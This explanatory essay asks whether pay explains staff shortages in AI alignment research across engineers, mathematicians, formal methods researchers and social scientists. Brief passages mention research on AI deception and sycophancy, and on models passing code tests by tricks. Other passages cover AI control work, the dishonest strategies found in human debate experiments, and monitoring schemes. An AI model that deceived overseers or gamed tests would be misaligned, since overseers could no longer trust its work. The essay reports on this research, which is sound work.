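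Few people who train in AI safety seem to leave for ordinary AI development. In a rough 2025 count of about 650 people who had taken part in nine fellowships, about 30 (4.5 per cent) worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The count doesn't show how many joined the labs' safety teams, the figure that matters most for nonprofits.

Researchers who want a lab job may also fail to get one. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed a small group for about five months after their fellowship. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but the programme found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and did. A third were doing independent research, 22 per cent were studying for a PhD, 6 per cent worked at technical safety organisations, and 17 per cent had no job yet. Nonprofits hired few of them, even though these people had no offer of the million dollars that an experienced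 lab researcher earns and would have taken a far smaller pay cut to join.

In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS Research, said hiring managers tell him that they have the money and the need, but that applicants aren't good enough. Fast-growing teams want recruits who can soon lead research and manage others. Managers at the labs can have 10 to 20 people reporting to them (Kidd believed one person at Anthropic had 18), so they don't have the time a junior engineer would take up.

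There is no shortage of junior candidates. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 programme, or 18 for each place. Kidd describes a shortage of experienced people, who are also the most likely to have lab offers. This makes the effects of pay and seniority hard to separate. When a nonprofit can't find a research lead, suitable candidates may exist but cost a million dollars to hire.

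Nonprofits are still growing. According to Kidd, FAR AI was doubling its staff every year, while Anthropic's main alignment team was tripling. If two teams of ten grew at those rates for two years, the nonprofit would have 40 people and the lab 90. The lab would employ a much larger share of the field without hiring anyone away from the nonprofit.

*Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. In it, highly cited AI researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move from universities to industry in the following year than average researchers ten years in. This ratio doesn't show how many people leave. If an average researcher ten years in had a one in 10,000 chance of moving, the younger, highly cited researcher's chance would still be only 1 per cent. The ratio also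 doesn't show that pay is the reason, since companies have far more computing power too.

Sanders and Schneier argue that universities shouldn't try to match the pay at AI labs. They cite research showing that larger teams produce more influential papers, and conclude that money does more good when spent on strong institutions than on pay packages for a few stars. They would raise pay for doctoral students and postdocs, limit it for prominent professors, and compete on intellectual freedom and public service.

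The evidence about teams doesn't settle whether stars are worth their pay, because a good team may need an excellent leader. Google DeepMind, one of the institutions Sanders and Schneier praise, pays very well. Freedom can also only partly make up for lower pay. Sanders and Schneier estimate that researchers accept roughly 20 per cent less pay to be allowed to publish, which is less than half the cut a new computer scientist takes at a university. Their proposal would probably do more to keep young researchers from leaving for ordinary companies than to keep the few with offers from frontier labs.

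### Does a lab job change the research?

If an interpretability researcher moves from a nonprofit to Anthropic and continues the same project, the number of people working on interpretability stays the same. Pay skews the mix of alignment research only if AI companies support different research from the places they recruit from.

Much empirical alignment research overlaps heavily with work done at AI companies. Kidd lists researchers at Redwood Research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind who work on overseeing and controlling AI systems, which he describes as one of the agendas the big companies pursue. Moving to one of these companies might even help a researcher's work, because the companies have larger models and more computing power.

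Geoffrey Irving once thought that most of the safety research he cared about belonged in labs. He left Google DeepMind for UK AISI in December 2023, expecting to give up technical research for policy advice. In *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), he calls this a mistake. Some research is best done inside a company, such as experiments that need full access to the newest models, but researchers there can come to see that work as the important part of the field. He thinks company culture and groupthink narrow their choices further, and that safety teams at different labs end up with similar strategies.

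Irving has worked both inside and outside AI companies, but he was recruiting for UK AISI and about to found a nonprofit, so he had a reason to stress the value of independent research. His career shows that people don't always take the highest-paying job. He left UK AISI for family reasons and returned to the San Francisco area, where the labs pay most, to start an alignment nonprofit.

If Irving is right, the effect of lab pay depends on a researcher's agenda. Someone who studies AI control can probably continue that work at a lab, but a machine learning researcher with an unusual idea that no lab supports has to choose between the idea and the salary. Alignment research could then become less varied even if the number of empirical researchers keeps growing.

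Some of the balance between research agendas is set before anyone gets a job offer. When Kidd spoke to The Cognitive Revolution, 71 per cent of MATS fellows were working on evaluations, interpretability, or oversight and control, while 12 per cent were in a group that included agent foundations. MATS chooses mentors largely on the advice of 20 to 40 senior people in the field, and adds others for variety because it thinks the advisers may be biased. Fellows work on what their mentors study, so this mix reflects what senior people think is promising more than it reflects salaries.

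### The dispute over high nonprofit pay

Some effective altruists object to nonprofits paying close to market rates, mainly because they worry that higher pay would attract less committed people. These researchers might choose questions that are interesting over ones that matter, and those who become managers might hire people like themselves, so the organisation would drift from its mission over several years.

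One proposal is to pay people at most 80 per cent of their market rate, and a smaller percentage the more they could earn elsewhere. Someone who could earn $200,000 might receive 60 per cent, or $120,000. A sociologist with an outside offer of $80,000 might take a 20 per cent cut, while an engineer with an offer of $400,000 would take a cut of at least 40 per cent. If an employer used this rule to test commitment, the test would therefore be much harder for engineers than for sociologists.

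The main reply is that accepting low pay is a poor measure of commitment to doing the most good. Many people in ordinary charities accept low salaries without sharing effective altruism's priorities, and some people who do share them have families to support or won't take a large pay cut. Survey research on the general public found a correlation of only 0.24 between generosity towards distant strangers and a preference for the most effective ways of helping, so one trait accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other.

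Critics of this evidence noted that a correlation of 0.24 is fairly large for personality research. The researchers had also chosen their survey questions partly for how well they predicted interest in effective altruism, which could distort the correlation in either direction. With a different measure of generosity, the correlation was 0.39, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation. Nobody in the survey was choosing a job. At most, the evidence shows that generous people don't always care about effectiveness, so an employer who wants both traits can't rely on low pay alone.

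Employers have other ways to test commitment. Anthropic asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according to Fore, who also reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about AI workers putting money before the mission. Candidates can fake an interview answer more easily than a willingness to take a pay cut, but a company that offers hundreds of thousands of dollars in shares can't use low pay as its filter.

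The dispute matters less than it seems for machine learning researchers with lab offers. Someone who joins METR for a salary equal to a lab's base pay still gives up more than half of what she could earn, so her choice remains a strong signal that money isn't her main motive. Nonprofits would have to pay far more than they do now to attract greedy engineers away from labs. The worry makes more sense for people with low outside offers, such as junior operations staff, for whom a nonprofit job may be the best-paid one available.

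Cost is a better argument against high pay. Suppose 100 researchers have outside offers of $1 million, and the amount they would give up to work on alignment follows the exponential distribution described earlier, with an average of $250,000. At a salary of $178,000, about 4 would join a nonprofit, and at $425,000 about 10 would. The six extra researchers would cost about $590,000 each, because the first four would get the raise too. A nonprofit with many promising projects and nobody to lead them might gladly pay that, but it might be too much for one that could train several juniors for the same money.

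Some nonprofits also hold pay down to protect their reputations. People who run grant funds say that high salaries invite suspicion of self-dealing, and some donors trust a charity less if its staff couldn't earn more elsewhere. This pressure most affects disciplines with high outside offers, because a $425,000 salary looks extravagant for a charity even if the person earning it gave up a larger one.

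### Are AI agents making engineers cheaper?

AI systems can now do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

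On these problems, an agent could measure whether a change had worked. It could try an idea, check the score and try another, which is much of what a machine learning engineer does on an established agenda. If agents can do this reliably, a nonprofit without star engineers could run experiments that used to require several of them.

Agents are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) asked models to pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about one time in 25. In November, Wang (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026) tested three newer models. Two scored close to chance and one below it, so progress on other tasks hasn't yet carried over to this one.

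This combination would make junior engineers easier to replace and senior researchers more valuable. Kidd expects AI tools to reduce the technical skill needed to contribute, and thinks managers could be the most sought-after staff within a year or two. Employers have begun to adjust. For example, UK AISI's 2026 advert requires applicants to be able to supervise AI agents and check their work. If Kidd is right, nonprofits will compete with labs less for people who write code and more for people who decide what the code should test, who are already harder to hire.

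Cheaper experiments wouldn't necessarily mean fewer engineers. In an invented example, an engineer costs $400,000 and a mathematician $200,000. Agents that cost $100,000 a year to run then let each engineer do the work of four. The cost of one engineer's former output falls from $400,000 to $125,000, less than a mathematician costs. Using the budget formula from earlier, and assuming that AI doesn't speed up mathematics as well, the result depends on σ, which measures how easily one discipline's work replaces the other's:

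| σ | Engineering work per mathematician | Engineers per mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises by about 80 per cent | falls by more than half |
| 2 | rises about tenfold | rises to about 2.6 times as many |

Whether σ is low or high, experimental work grows relative to theory. When σ is low, the funder soon has enough experiments and needs fewer people to run them. When σ is high, experiments become such good value that she moves money out of theory and hires more engineers than before.

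So far, the labs' pay and hiring don't suggest that engineers are getting cheaper. Anthropic raised its salary range for alignment researchers in early 2026, when AI tools already wrote much of the code, and Fortune China counted more than 500 open roles at the company in August. Demand from the labs may be growing faster than agents can replace people. A nonprofit that buys access to the same agents gets more research from each engineer, but so do the labs it competes with for staff.

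## Does pay explain the shortage of mathematicians and formal methods researchers?

Pay explains little of the shortage of early-career mathematicians, because alignment nonprofits usually offer them more than universities do. It could explain more of the shortage of formal methods researchers, since companies want the same skills. Pay has also become a bigger factor in the shortage of senior mathematicians since 2025, as AI companies have begun to recruit them.

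### What alignment groups offer mathematicians

A new mathematics PhD in the United States expects to earn about $70,000 as a postdoc or $150,000 at a company. Four groups that do theoretical alignment research have published their pay.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for mathematical arguments, less strict than proofs, that explain how a neural network behaves. It advertised salaries of $150,000–400,000 in early 2022 and offered the same range in 2023. Simplex has offered $140,000–200,000. Timaeus based the hourly rates in its January 2026 advert, *Research Scientist and Research Engineer Roles*, on salaries of $80,000–160,000. In *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, Kosoy offered $60,000–180,000 for work towards a mathematical theory of agents.

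The table uses the lowest salary in each range, which is the likeliest one for a new PhD.

| Employer | Lowest salary | Pay cut from a postdoc | Pay cut from a company job |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | $150,000 | −$80,000 | $0 |
| Simplex | $140,000 | −$70,000 | $10,000 |
| Timaeus | $80,000 | −$10,000 | $70,000 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | $60,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

A mathematician would earn more at three of the four alignment groups than in a postdoc. If pay were the main obstacle, these groups should have recruited easily from universities and had trouble hiring only people who could work for companies.

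### What kept the groups small

ARC had two researchers in early 2022 and three permanent ones in 2023, and McAleese counted four in 2025. In January 2024 it paused hiring and said it wouldn't process expressions of interest until later that year. The announcement gave no reason, so ARC may have lacked money, supervisors or good candidates. But if its main problem had been that people refused its salaries, it would have had little reason to stop looking at applications.

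Most people join ARC as visiting researchers, usually for ten weeks, and the requirements for going straight into a permanent post are much higher. In 2023, ARC expected to invite about half of its visitors to stay. Visits let ARC see how people work before hiring them, but they take up supervisors' time. Researchers typically discussed their work with an adviser twice a week, and a team of three can't do that for many newcomers at once.

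Some pure mathematicians do move into alignment research. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, George Robinson came to ARC from a doctorate in algebraic number theory at Oxford, and he now mentors others.

Kosoy wanted someone who could solve open problems "with minimal or no guidance", which would rule out most new PhDs. When a reader suggested advertising on a job board for academic mathematicians, she replied that she didn't understand the academic job market and hadn't planned to search that widely yet. Many mathematicians who would have accepted the salary probably never saw the advert.

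Kosoy later tried to raise money for a third researcher on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. She reports in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that her group of two had spent about $400,000 from five funders in the previous year. The appeal raised nothing. Manifund is only one source of money, but in this case Kosoy had no salary to offer, so no mathematician could have turned the job down over pay.

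Timaeus had jobs to offer, but many were insecure. It tied some contracts to grants of six months to a year and couldn't promise anything after that. Its hourly rates of $50–100 come to $104,000–208,000 for a full year, but they include a premium of about 30 per cent to make up for the lack of health insurance and paid leave. In April 2026 Timaeus was looking for three research scientists and an engineer, and didn't require detailed knowledge of singular learning theory. McAleese counted eight FTEs at Timaeus, so four hires would increase its staff by half.

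### Why MIRI stopped

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, then moved in 2017 to research that needed much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the newer research had "largely failed", because he and MIRI's cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it. MIRI says it scaled back its alignment research at about that time (MIRI, 2024). It continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale.

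In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication first. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and more hopeful about international agreements to halt the most advanced AI development. The public and policymakers had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. One person at MIRI disagreed, arguing that its comparative advantage in the longer run was research. Neither side attributed the change to salaries or to trouble finding mathematicians.

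MIRI's agent foundations team lost their jobs in mid-2024. That August, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month and hadn't secured any money to continue. So at least one experienced researcher wanted to do this work but had no funding for it. An employer's loss of confidence in the research can explain his situation, but a large pay cut can't.

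### A funder offers much more

Two years later, in 2026, Coefficient Giving did pay. Researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus founded Resolution that year, the nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving had left the institute to start. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen names five members who will continue research in the spirit of MIRI's. They include Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both of whom had been on MIRI's team. By McAleese's 2025 count, the entire agenda had only eight FTEs.

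Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, but less than the labs once shares are included. Its advert for philosophers, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, lists $236,000 and $346,000 for the two levels at which most strong researchers would join, and $930,000 for the highest. If mathematicians are on the same scale, a new recruit would earn at least three times as much as a postdoc.

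Mathematicians have applied in large numbers. One mathematician leaving academia for AI safety reported that Resolution's learning theory team had stopped taking new applications because it couldn't process the ones it had. Resolution created posts and raised pay at the same time, so we can't tell how many people would have come for less. For Demski, at least, the existence of a post probably mattered more than the pay, since he had been seeking funding before anyone offered salaries like these.

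Resolution acknowledges in its launch announcement that funders have trouble spending money because there are too few experienced researchers to found teams, and that it may make this worse by recruiting the same people. It doesn't plan to hire anyone who still needs substantial mentoring. Its high salaries could therefore draw supervisors away from small groups where new mathematicians might have trained, which would increase the number of theorists now but reduce it later.

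When it launched, Resolution aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years. A job listing on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* describes a faster plan to reach more than 60 staff in six months. Some of them will be engineers and operations staff, but Resolution could still have more theorists than McAleese found in the whole field.

### Tenure, slow results and unclear problems

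A postdoc is also worth more than its salary to someone who hopes to become a professor. A hypothetical mathematician who spent three years at a nonprofit on $150,000 a year, instead of as a postdoc on $70,000, would earn $240,000 more. But if leaving academia lowered her chance of a permanent professorship by 20 percentage points, she would lose overall if she valued that professorship at more than $1.2 million. Higher pay could make up for the loss, so some of the reluctance to leave that looks like love of academic life may instead reflect a financial loss that salary figures don't capture. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work at Timaeus, but few people with tenure do the same.

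Slow results increase the risk. *Work with me on agent foundations*, an advert for an independent fellowship, reports that questions in this area seem to take longer than three months to answer. Yet visits to ARC usually last ten weeks, as does a 2026 fellowship in agent foundations at Dovetail, so a good mathematician could finish either with no result to show the next employer. The advert also illustrates the shortage of mentors, since the mentor offering the fellowship puts their own mathematics at the level of a second-year graduate student and warns that applicants may know more.

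Some mathematicians who have looked at the problems doubt they can solve them. In a 2026 forum discussion, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one commenter called many of the problems either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. The commenter's example was counterlogicals, which are claims about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. An agent choosing between two actions may need to evaluate what would happen if its program returned an output that it logically cannot return. No such situation exists, so researchers must first settle the philosophical question of what properties a sensible answer should have. Higher pay would attract more people to that question but would not make it clearer.

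Other problems are better defined. UK AISI's call for learning theory research includes one from Kosoy's agenda, which is to find a language for describing possible worlds in which an agent can both learn and plan well, with a computing time that grows only polynomially with the length of the description. A mathematician can start on that without settling what an agent is. Lionel Levine, a mathematician who took part in the forum discussion, has released more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research agendas. He generated them with AI models while writing a survey for mathematicians. If a lack of clear problems has kept people out, collections like this should bring some of them in at current salaries.

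### Who else wants formal methods researchers

Formal methods researchers can move to a company without retraining. Chip makers verify processor designs because they can't easily correct a flaw after manufacture, and cloud companies such as Amazon verify software that many customers rely on. AI companies now do verification work too.

MIRI's *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016) invited people who knew languages such as Agda, Coq or Lean, in which a computer can check proofs, to build theorem provers that could reason about systems like themselves. Nine years later the French AI company Mistral, which had just raised $2 billion, used the Lean community's message board to recruit people who could build a model that writes proofs. Jiang (2025), in *AI for formal math researcher at Mistral AI*, promised industry-leading pay, hundreds of specialised processors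 per person and the freedom to publish. Universities usually compensate for low pay with that freedom, so it is hard for them to compete with an employer that offers it and also pays well.

Machine-checked proofs are also useful for training AI. A model that learns to write code by passing tests may pass them with a trick that doesn't solve the problem. A proof has to cover every case, so it leaves less room for tricks. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad expects frontier labs to want verification tasks for this reason, which would give the labs a commercial reason to hire people who design them.

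A new PhD in this field who takes a $70,000 academic postdoc earns $80,000–110,000 a year less than the typical salary at an American company. British posts pay about as little. The Topos Institute's *Postdoctoral Researcher [UK-2026-TTT]* post in Oxford offers £47,665–52,430 (about $64,000–71,000) a year for two years. The institute makes CatColab, a mathematical modelling tool that Ammann lists among the works behind ARIA's programme.

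### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million programme is an example of a funder offering formal methods researchers a lot of money. It began in mid-2024 under davidad and will end in late 2027. It originally had three parts: mathematical tools for describing systems and proving things about them, machine learning to produce AI that could use those tools, and applications.

ARIA (2025) planned to fund the machine learning work with a single grant of £18 million to an organisation with very strong security. That is about $24 million, which would have paid eight people $1 million a year each for three years, with nothing left for computing power. Competing with frontier labs on that budget would have been difficult.

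But ARIA cancelled the grant because frontier models had progressed, not because of the cost of engineers. Shortly before applications closed, davidad told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose no team. The agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

Ammann took over the programme and published its revised thesis in May 2026. The tools now have four strands:

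- Theory, to describe systems that mix software, physical processes and chance in one mathematical language.
- Infrastructure, so that many AI agents can write, store and check proofs in parallel.
- Ways for people to direct and review the agents' work.
- Social and institutional questions, such as who decides which risks are acceptable.

The applications start with cybersecurity. Ammann also gives a political reason for the change. Under the first thesis, the programme hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that lets through only actions it can verify. She now considers timely agreement less likely, so the programme aims instead to make society harder to damage, for example with software that attackers can't exploit.

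By May 2026 ARIA had committed all its money for tools and had funds left only for applications. It had therefore found enough teams at the pay it offered, and a logician who wanted to join the theory work that summer would have been too late at any salary. ARIA also funded some mathematicians outside formal methods. Dovetail's fellowship in agent foundations is part of an ARIA project, and Kosoy's group has received ARIA money. Other teams on ARIA's *Funded projects* page study how the public could help govern the technology.

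### Professors who didn't have to leave

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) took another approach with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation set up by Tuna and Moskovitz. The programme's calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024 covered the safety of robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems that use machine learning. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, most of the researchers chosen for the programme came from control theory, formal methods or the study of systems that combine software with physical machinery.

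A professor who works on AI safety with an NSF grant keeps her salary and tenure, so she takes no pay cut. The NSF programme removed that obstacle and attracted researchers from disciplines where alignment groups struggle to recruit. About 80 people took part in the workshop, including government staff and machine learning researchers as well as grant holders, but McAleese counted one full-time equivalent working on provably safe AI worldwide. Part of the apparent shortage therefore depends on who is counted as working on alignment.

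The work also differs from most alignment research. It deals with safety properties that can be defined precisely, such as keeping a drone away from the ceiling, and there is no such definition yet for honesty in a language model. The programme is good evidence that formal methods researchers will work on safe AI when a grant fits their careers, but weaker evidence that they would choose the problems alignment researchers care most about.

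### Is guaranteed-safe AI small because people doubt it?

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that anyone can model the world or specify what counts as safe well enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that any guarantee applies to a simplified model and may fail in reality. He gives the example of the Perseverance lander. Engineers could show that its software would run as designed, but nobody had a proof that the lander would reach the surface of Mars safely. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because people can't fully quantify what they don't know.

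*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proponent's reply, says that a model can be imprecise and still be correct. If a model states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and it does, then a proof that relies on that limit holds whatever the exact temperature is. A monitor can compare the running system with the model and hand control to a simpler backup when the two diverge. The proof then has to show only that the backup could still recover the system a couple of steps from now, which is much easier than proving that nothing will ever go wrong.

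The two sides also disagree about biology. Dickson thinks predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. The proponent would check only whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. This test is cautious enough that it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

Dickson's objection about timing is harder to answer. He accepts that AI will help with proofs, but argues that most of the difficulty lies in modelling the world and specifying safety, and that an AI that can do both may already be too dangerous. The proponent expects AI assistants to help people write models well before then, much as they help programmers, and wants people to be able to read and check every model.

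The reply doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and it doesn't claim that the approach can control a very advanced AI's goals. The best applications it gives are power grids, supply chains and software. A funder who mainly worries that a general-purpose model will deceive its overseers would therefore have a reason to hire an interpretability researcher over a logician, even if the logician cost nothing. That choice wouldn't count as skew under the definition used here.

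Specialists share some of the doubts. The NSF workshop, which included many formal verification practitioners, reported that formal verification scales badly to large systems and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. A verifier can check that a car never exceeds a speed limit, but before it can check that the car brakes for pedestrians, someone has to write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. These doubts probably explain more of the agenda's small size than pay does, because they affect how many posts funders create. But no survey seems to have asked formal methods researchers why they work on something else, so any estimate of how much more would be a guess.

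### AI agents that write proofs

Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. Anthropic had published the proof in September. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by the company's staff took 24 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

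Formal proof used to require specialists who spent months or years translating each step into a language that a computer could check. If AI agents do the translation, funders no longer need to outbid chip makers for those specialists, which would reduce the shortage without raising anyone's pay.

Writing a specification is a different problem from proving that a system meets it. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: for whole numbers above zero, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Everyone agrees what it means, so a valid proof settles it. One of davidad's first targets was a verified firewall for the connections between sites such as power stations. If its specification required only that each message carry an approved address, agents could prove that the firewall enforced this rule, but an attacker could still get in by forging an address, because the specification didn't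 account for forgery. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as agents take over the proofs, and part of her programme is about helping people find what they left out.

How this affects specialists' pay depends on how much verified software people want. In an invented example, a specialist takes one month to specify a component and eleven to prove it correct. Agents then reduce the proof to one month of supervision, so she can finish six components a year instead of one. If her employer still needs only one a year, it has two months of work for her. If it wants twelve, it must hire a second specialist, and each will spend half their time on specifications, up from a twelfth. Pay would then rise for people who can write good specifications, while those whose main skill is finding proofs would lose their advantage.

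Computer-checked mathematics already has too few expert reviewers. Mathlib is a large shared library of computer-checked mathematics that several AI provers use. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mathematical Research Engineer, Mathlib Initiative*, more than 400 contributions were waiting for expert review, with another 1,000 outside the queue. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but experts still decide what should go in the library.

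Agent foundations may gain less from automated proof, because its researchers are still looking for the right definitions. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Resolution's agent foundations team joined partly to try speeding up research with AI, but Gillen isn't sure how much AI will help.

### How much can pay account for?

Demand from AI companies has raised the best offers mathematicians get outside academia. The mathematician who began the forum discussion reported that senior colleagues were leaving for frontier labs, and that many who stayed feared AI would make their work worthless. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, left to work on safety at OpenAI. The pay cut from joining a nonprofit is therefore growing for the most sought-after mathematicians. It may be shrinking for others if AI makes academic jobs scarcer or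 less attractive.

The exponential model from earlier, with the same invented average of $100,000, gives a rough idea of how much this matters.

| Candidate | Pay cut | Share who would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician choosing between ARC and a postdoc | −$80,000 | 100% |
| Mathematician choosing between Timaeus's lowest salary and a company | $70,000 | 50% |
| Formal methods researcher choosing between safety work as a postdoc and a company | $80,000–110,000 | 33–45% |
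| Mathematician choosing between $451,000 at Resolution and $1 million at a lab | $549,000 | 0.4% |

Salary explains almost none of the shortage among new mathematics PhDs who would otherwise take postdocs, though job security might explain some of it. Among those with company offers, closing the pay gap at Timaeus would at most double the number who accept jobs there, and only if there were posts for them.

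Pay could explain more of the shortage in formal methods. In this example, eliminating the pay cut would bring in two to three times as many people. But ARIA spent its budget for tools without eliminating the pay cut, so low pay doesn't seem to have kept it from using much of that money. Even if the number of formal methods researchers tripled, there would still be far fewer of them than empirical researchers.

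Pay probably matters most for the few senior mathematicians with offers from labs, and the field loses a mentor each time one leaves. Some, like Tsimerman, will work on safety at the lab, but whether they still work on theory will depend on what the lab lets them study.

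## Does pay explain the shortage of social scientists?

Pay explains very little of the shortage of social scientists in alignment research. They usually cost the least to hire of the four disciplines, so a funder choosing on price would hire many of them. Yet McAleese counted only 13 FTEs in the groups closest to social science. The main reason seems to be that employers create few posts for them. Many of those posts also require programming or machine learning skills.

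### The argument for studying people

The best-known case for hiring social scientists is *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) by Irving and Askell, who were both then at OpenAI. They argued that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers have to ask people which answers or actions are better and train AI systems on the replies. If the replies are wrong, the system learns the wrong thing, however good the machine learning is.

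People give wrong answers because they have biases, because they may not know enough medicine and law to judge a malpractice case, for example, and because some questions take more thought than anyone has time for. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. People's judgements of how wrong an action is, for instance, can depend on whether the question includes the word "morally".

Debate is one proposed way to get better judgements. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. In Irving and Askell's example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow the argument even if they knew none of this beforehand. Proponents hope that honest debaters will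 usually win, because their opponents can't find real flaws in what they say.

Whether debate works depends on the judge. A judge who changes her mind when a debater points out her bias could reach better answers than she would alone, but one who enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed would reward the AI for confirming them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, and they didn't know whether most people are above it.

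Models in 2019 couldn't hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the AI debaters as well as the judge. One debater would be honest and the other would lie, and the experimenters, who knew the right answer, would see whether the judge found it. This would take skill in designing experiments on people, but it wouldn't "require an ML background". For instance, the experimenters would have to make sure that the liar was good at lying and didn't give herself away by her tone of voice.

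Their informal trials showed how easily such an experiment can go wrong. In one debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question, which the honest debater didn't notice, and believed the liar. In a later debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater.

OpenAI announced the article in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), where it said it planned to hire social scientists to work on these experiments full time. Its researchers had also helped organise a workshop with social scientists at Stanford.

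### What the human debates found

OpenAI did run the experiments. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* lists the team's main researchers in late 2019 as Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving. Barnes had previously been research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist. Ouyang came closest to the kind of person the article asked for, since he has a doctorate in cognitive psychology from Stanford, according to Scale AI's *OpenAI’s InstructGPT* (2022). It is unclear whether OpenAI hired him because of his doctorate.

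The project began much like ordinary social science. Debaters exchanged short messages, and the team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read nothing or only a single explanation that might be wrong. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when judges spent about an hour on them.

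The team then gave up large samples and set a simpler target of having judges find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes. The questions were physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts.

Whenever liars found a way to win, the researchers changed the rules. Liars dodged questions, so the researchers made each round focus on one disputed claim. Liars then made ambiguous statements and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. The researchers responded by adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of her opponent from earlier in the debate, who doesn't know how the argument has gone since. Developers can copy an AI system this way, but people can't be copied, so the team approximated it with two people on each side.

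The next, harder problem was that a liar could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither debater could find the flaw in it. Even if the honest debater was sure there was a flaw, the liar could challenge her to point it out. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said there is still no good solution, and that the same problem could affect any method in which AI systems help people supervise AI. Experiments on people found this weakness before anyone described it in theory, which is good evidence that the experiments were worth running.

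However, the research had also moved away from measuring how a population of judges behaves, which is the kind of work social scientists are trained to do. The team was now inventing, breaking and repairing the rules of a game, which is closer to mechanism design. Cross-examination even came with a proof that it lets debate settle a much larger class of problems in theory. By April 2021 Barnes had stopped working on debate, as she told Filan (2021), who hosts an AI safety podcast.

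A later experiment at New York University had more encouraging results. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the research, the experimenters hired half of the university's debate team to argue about stories that the judges couldn't read, though debaters could show them verified quotations. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges were significantly more accurate after a debate, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right.

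The result applies to only one kind of task. A debater who is right about a story can often quote the passage that proves it, but a physics puzzle has no such passage to quote. That may be why debate worked better here than at OpenAI.

### Where the researchers went

Askell, a philosopher, left OpenAI in 2021 to join the group that founded Anthropic. According to Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, she now leads the team that shapes the character of Anthropic's model Claude and is the main author of the document that describes how Claude should behave. Ouyang became lead author of the paper on InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human feedback to follow instructions. Both kept working on how models learn from people, but mainly by training models.

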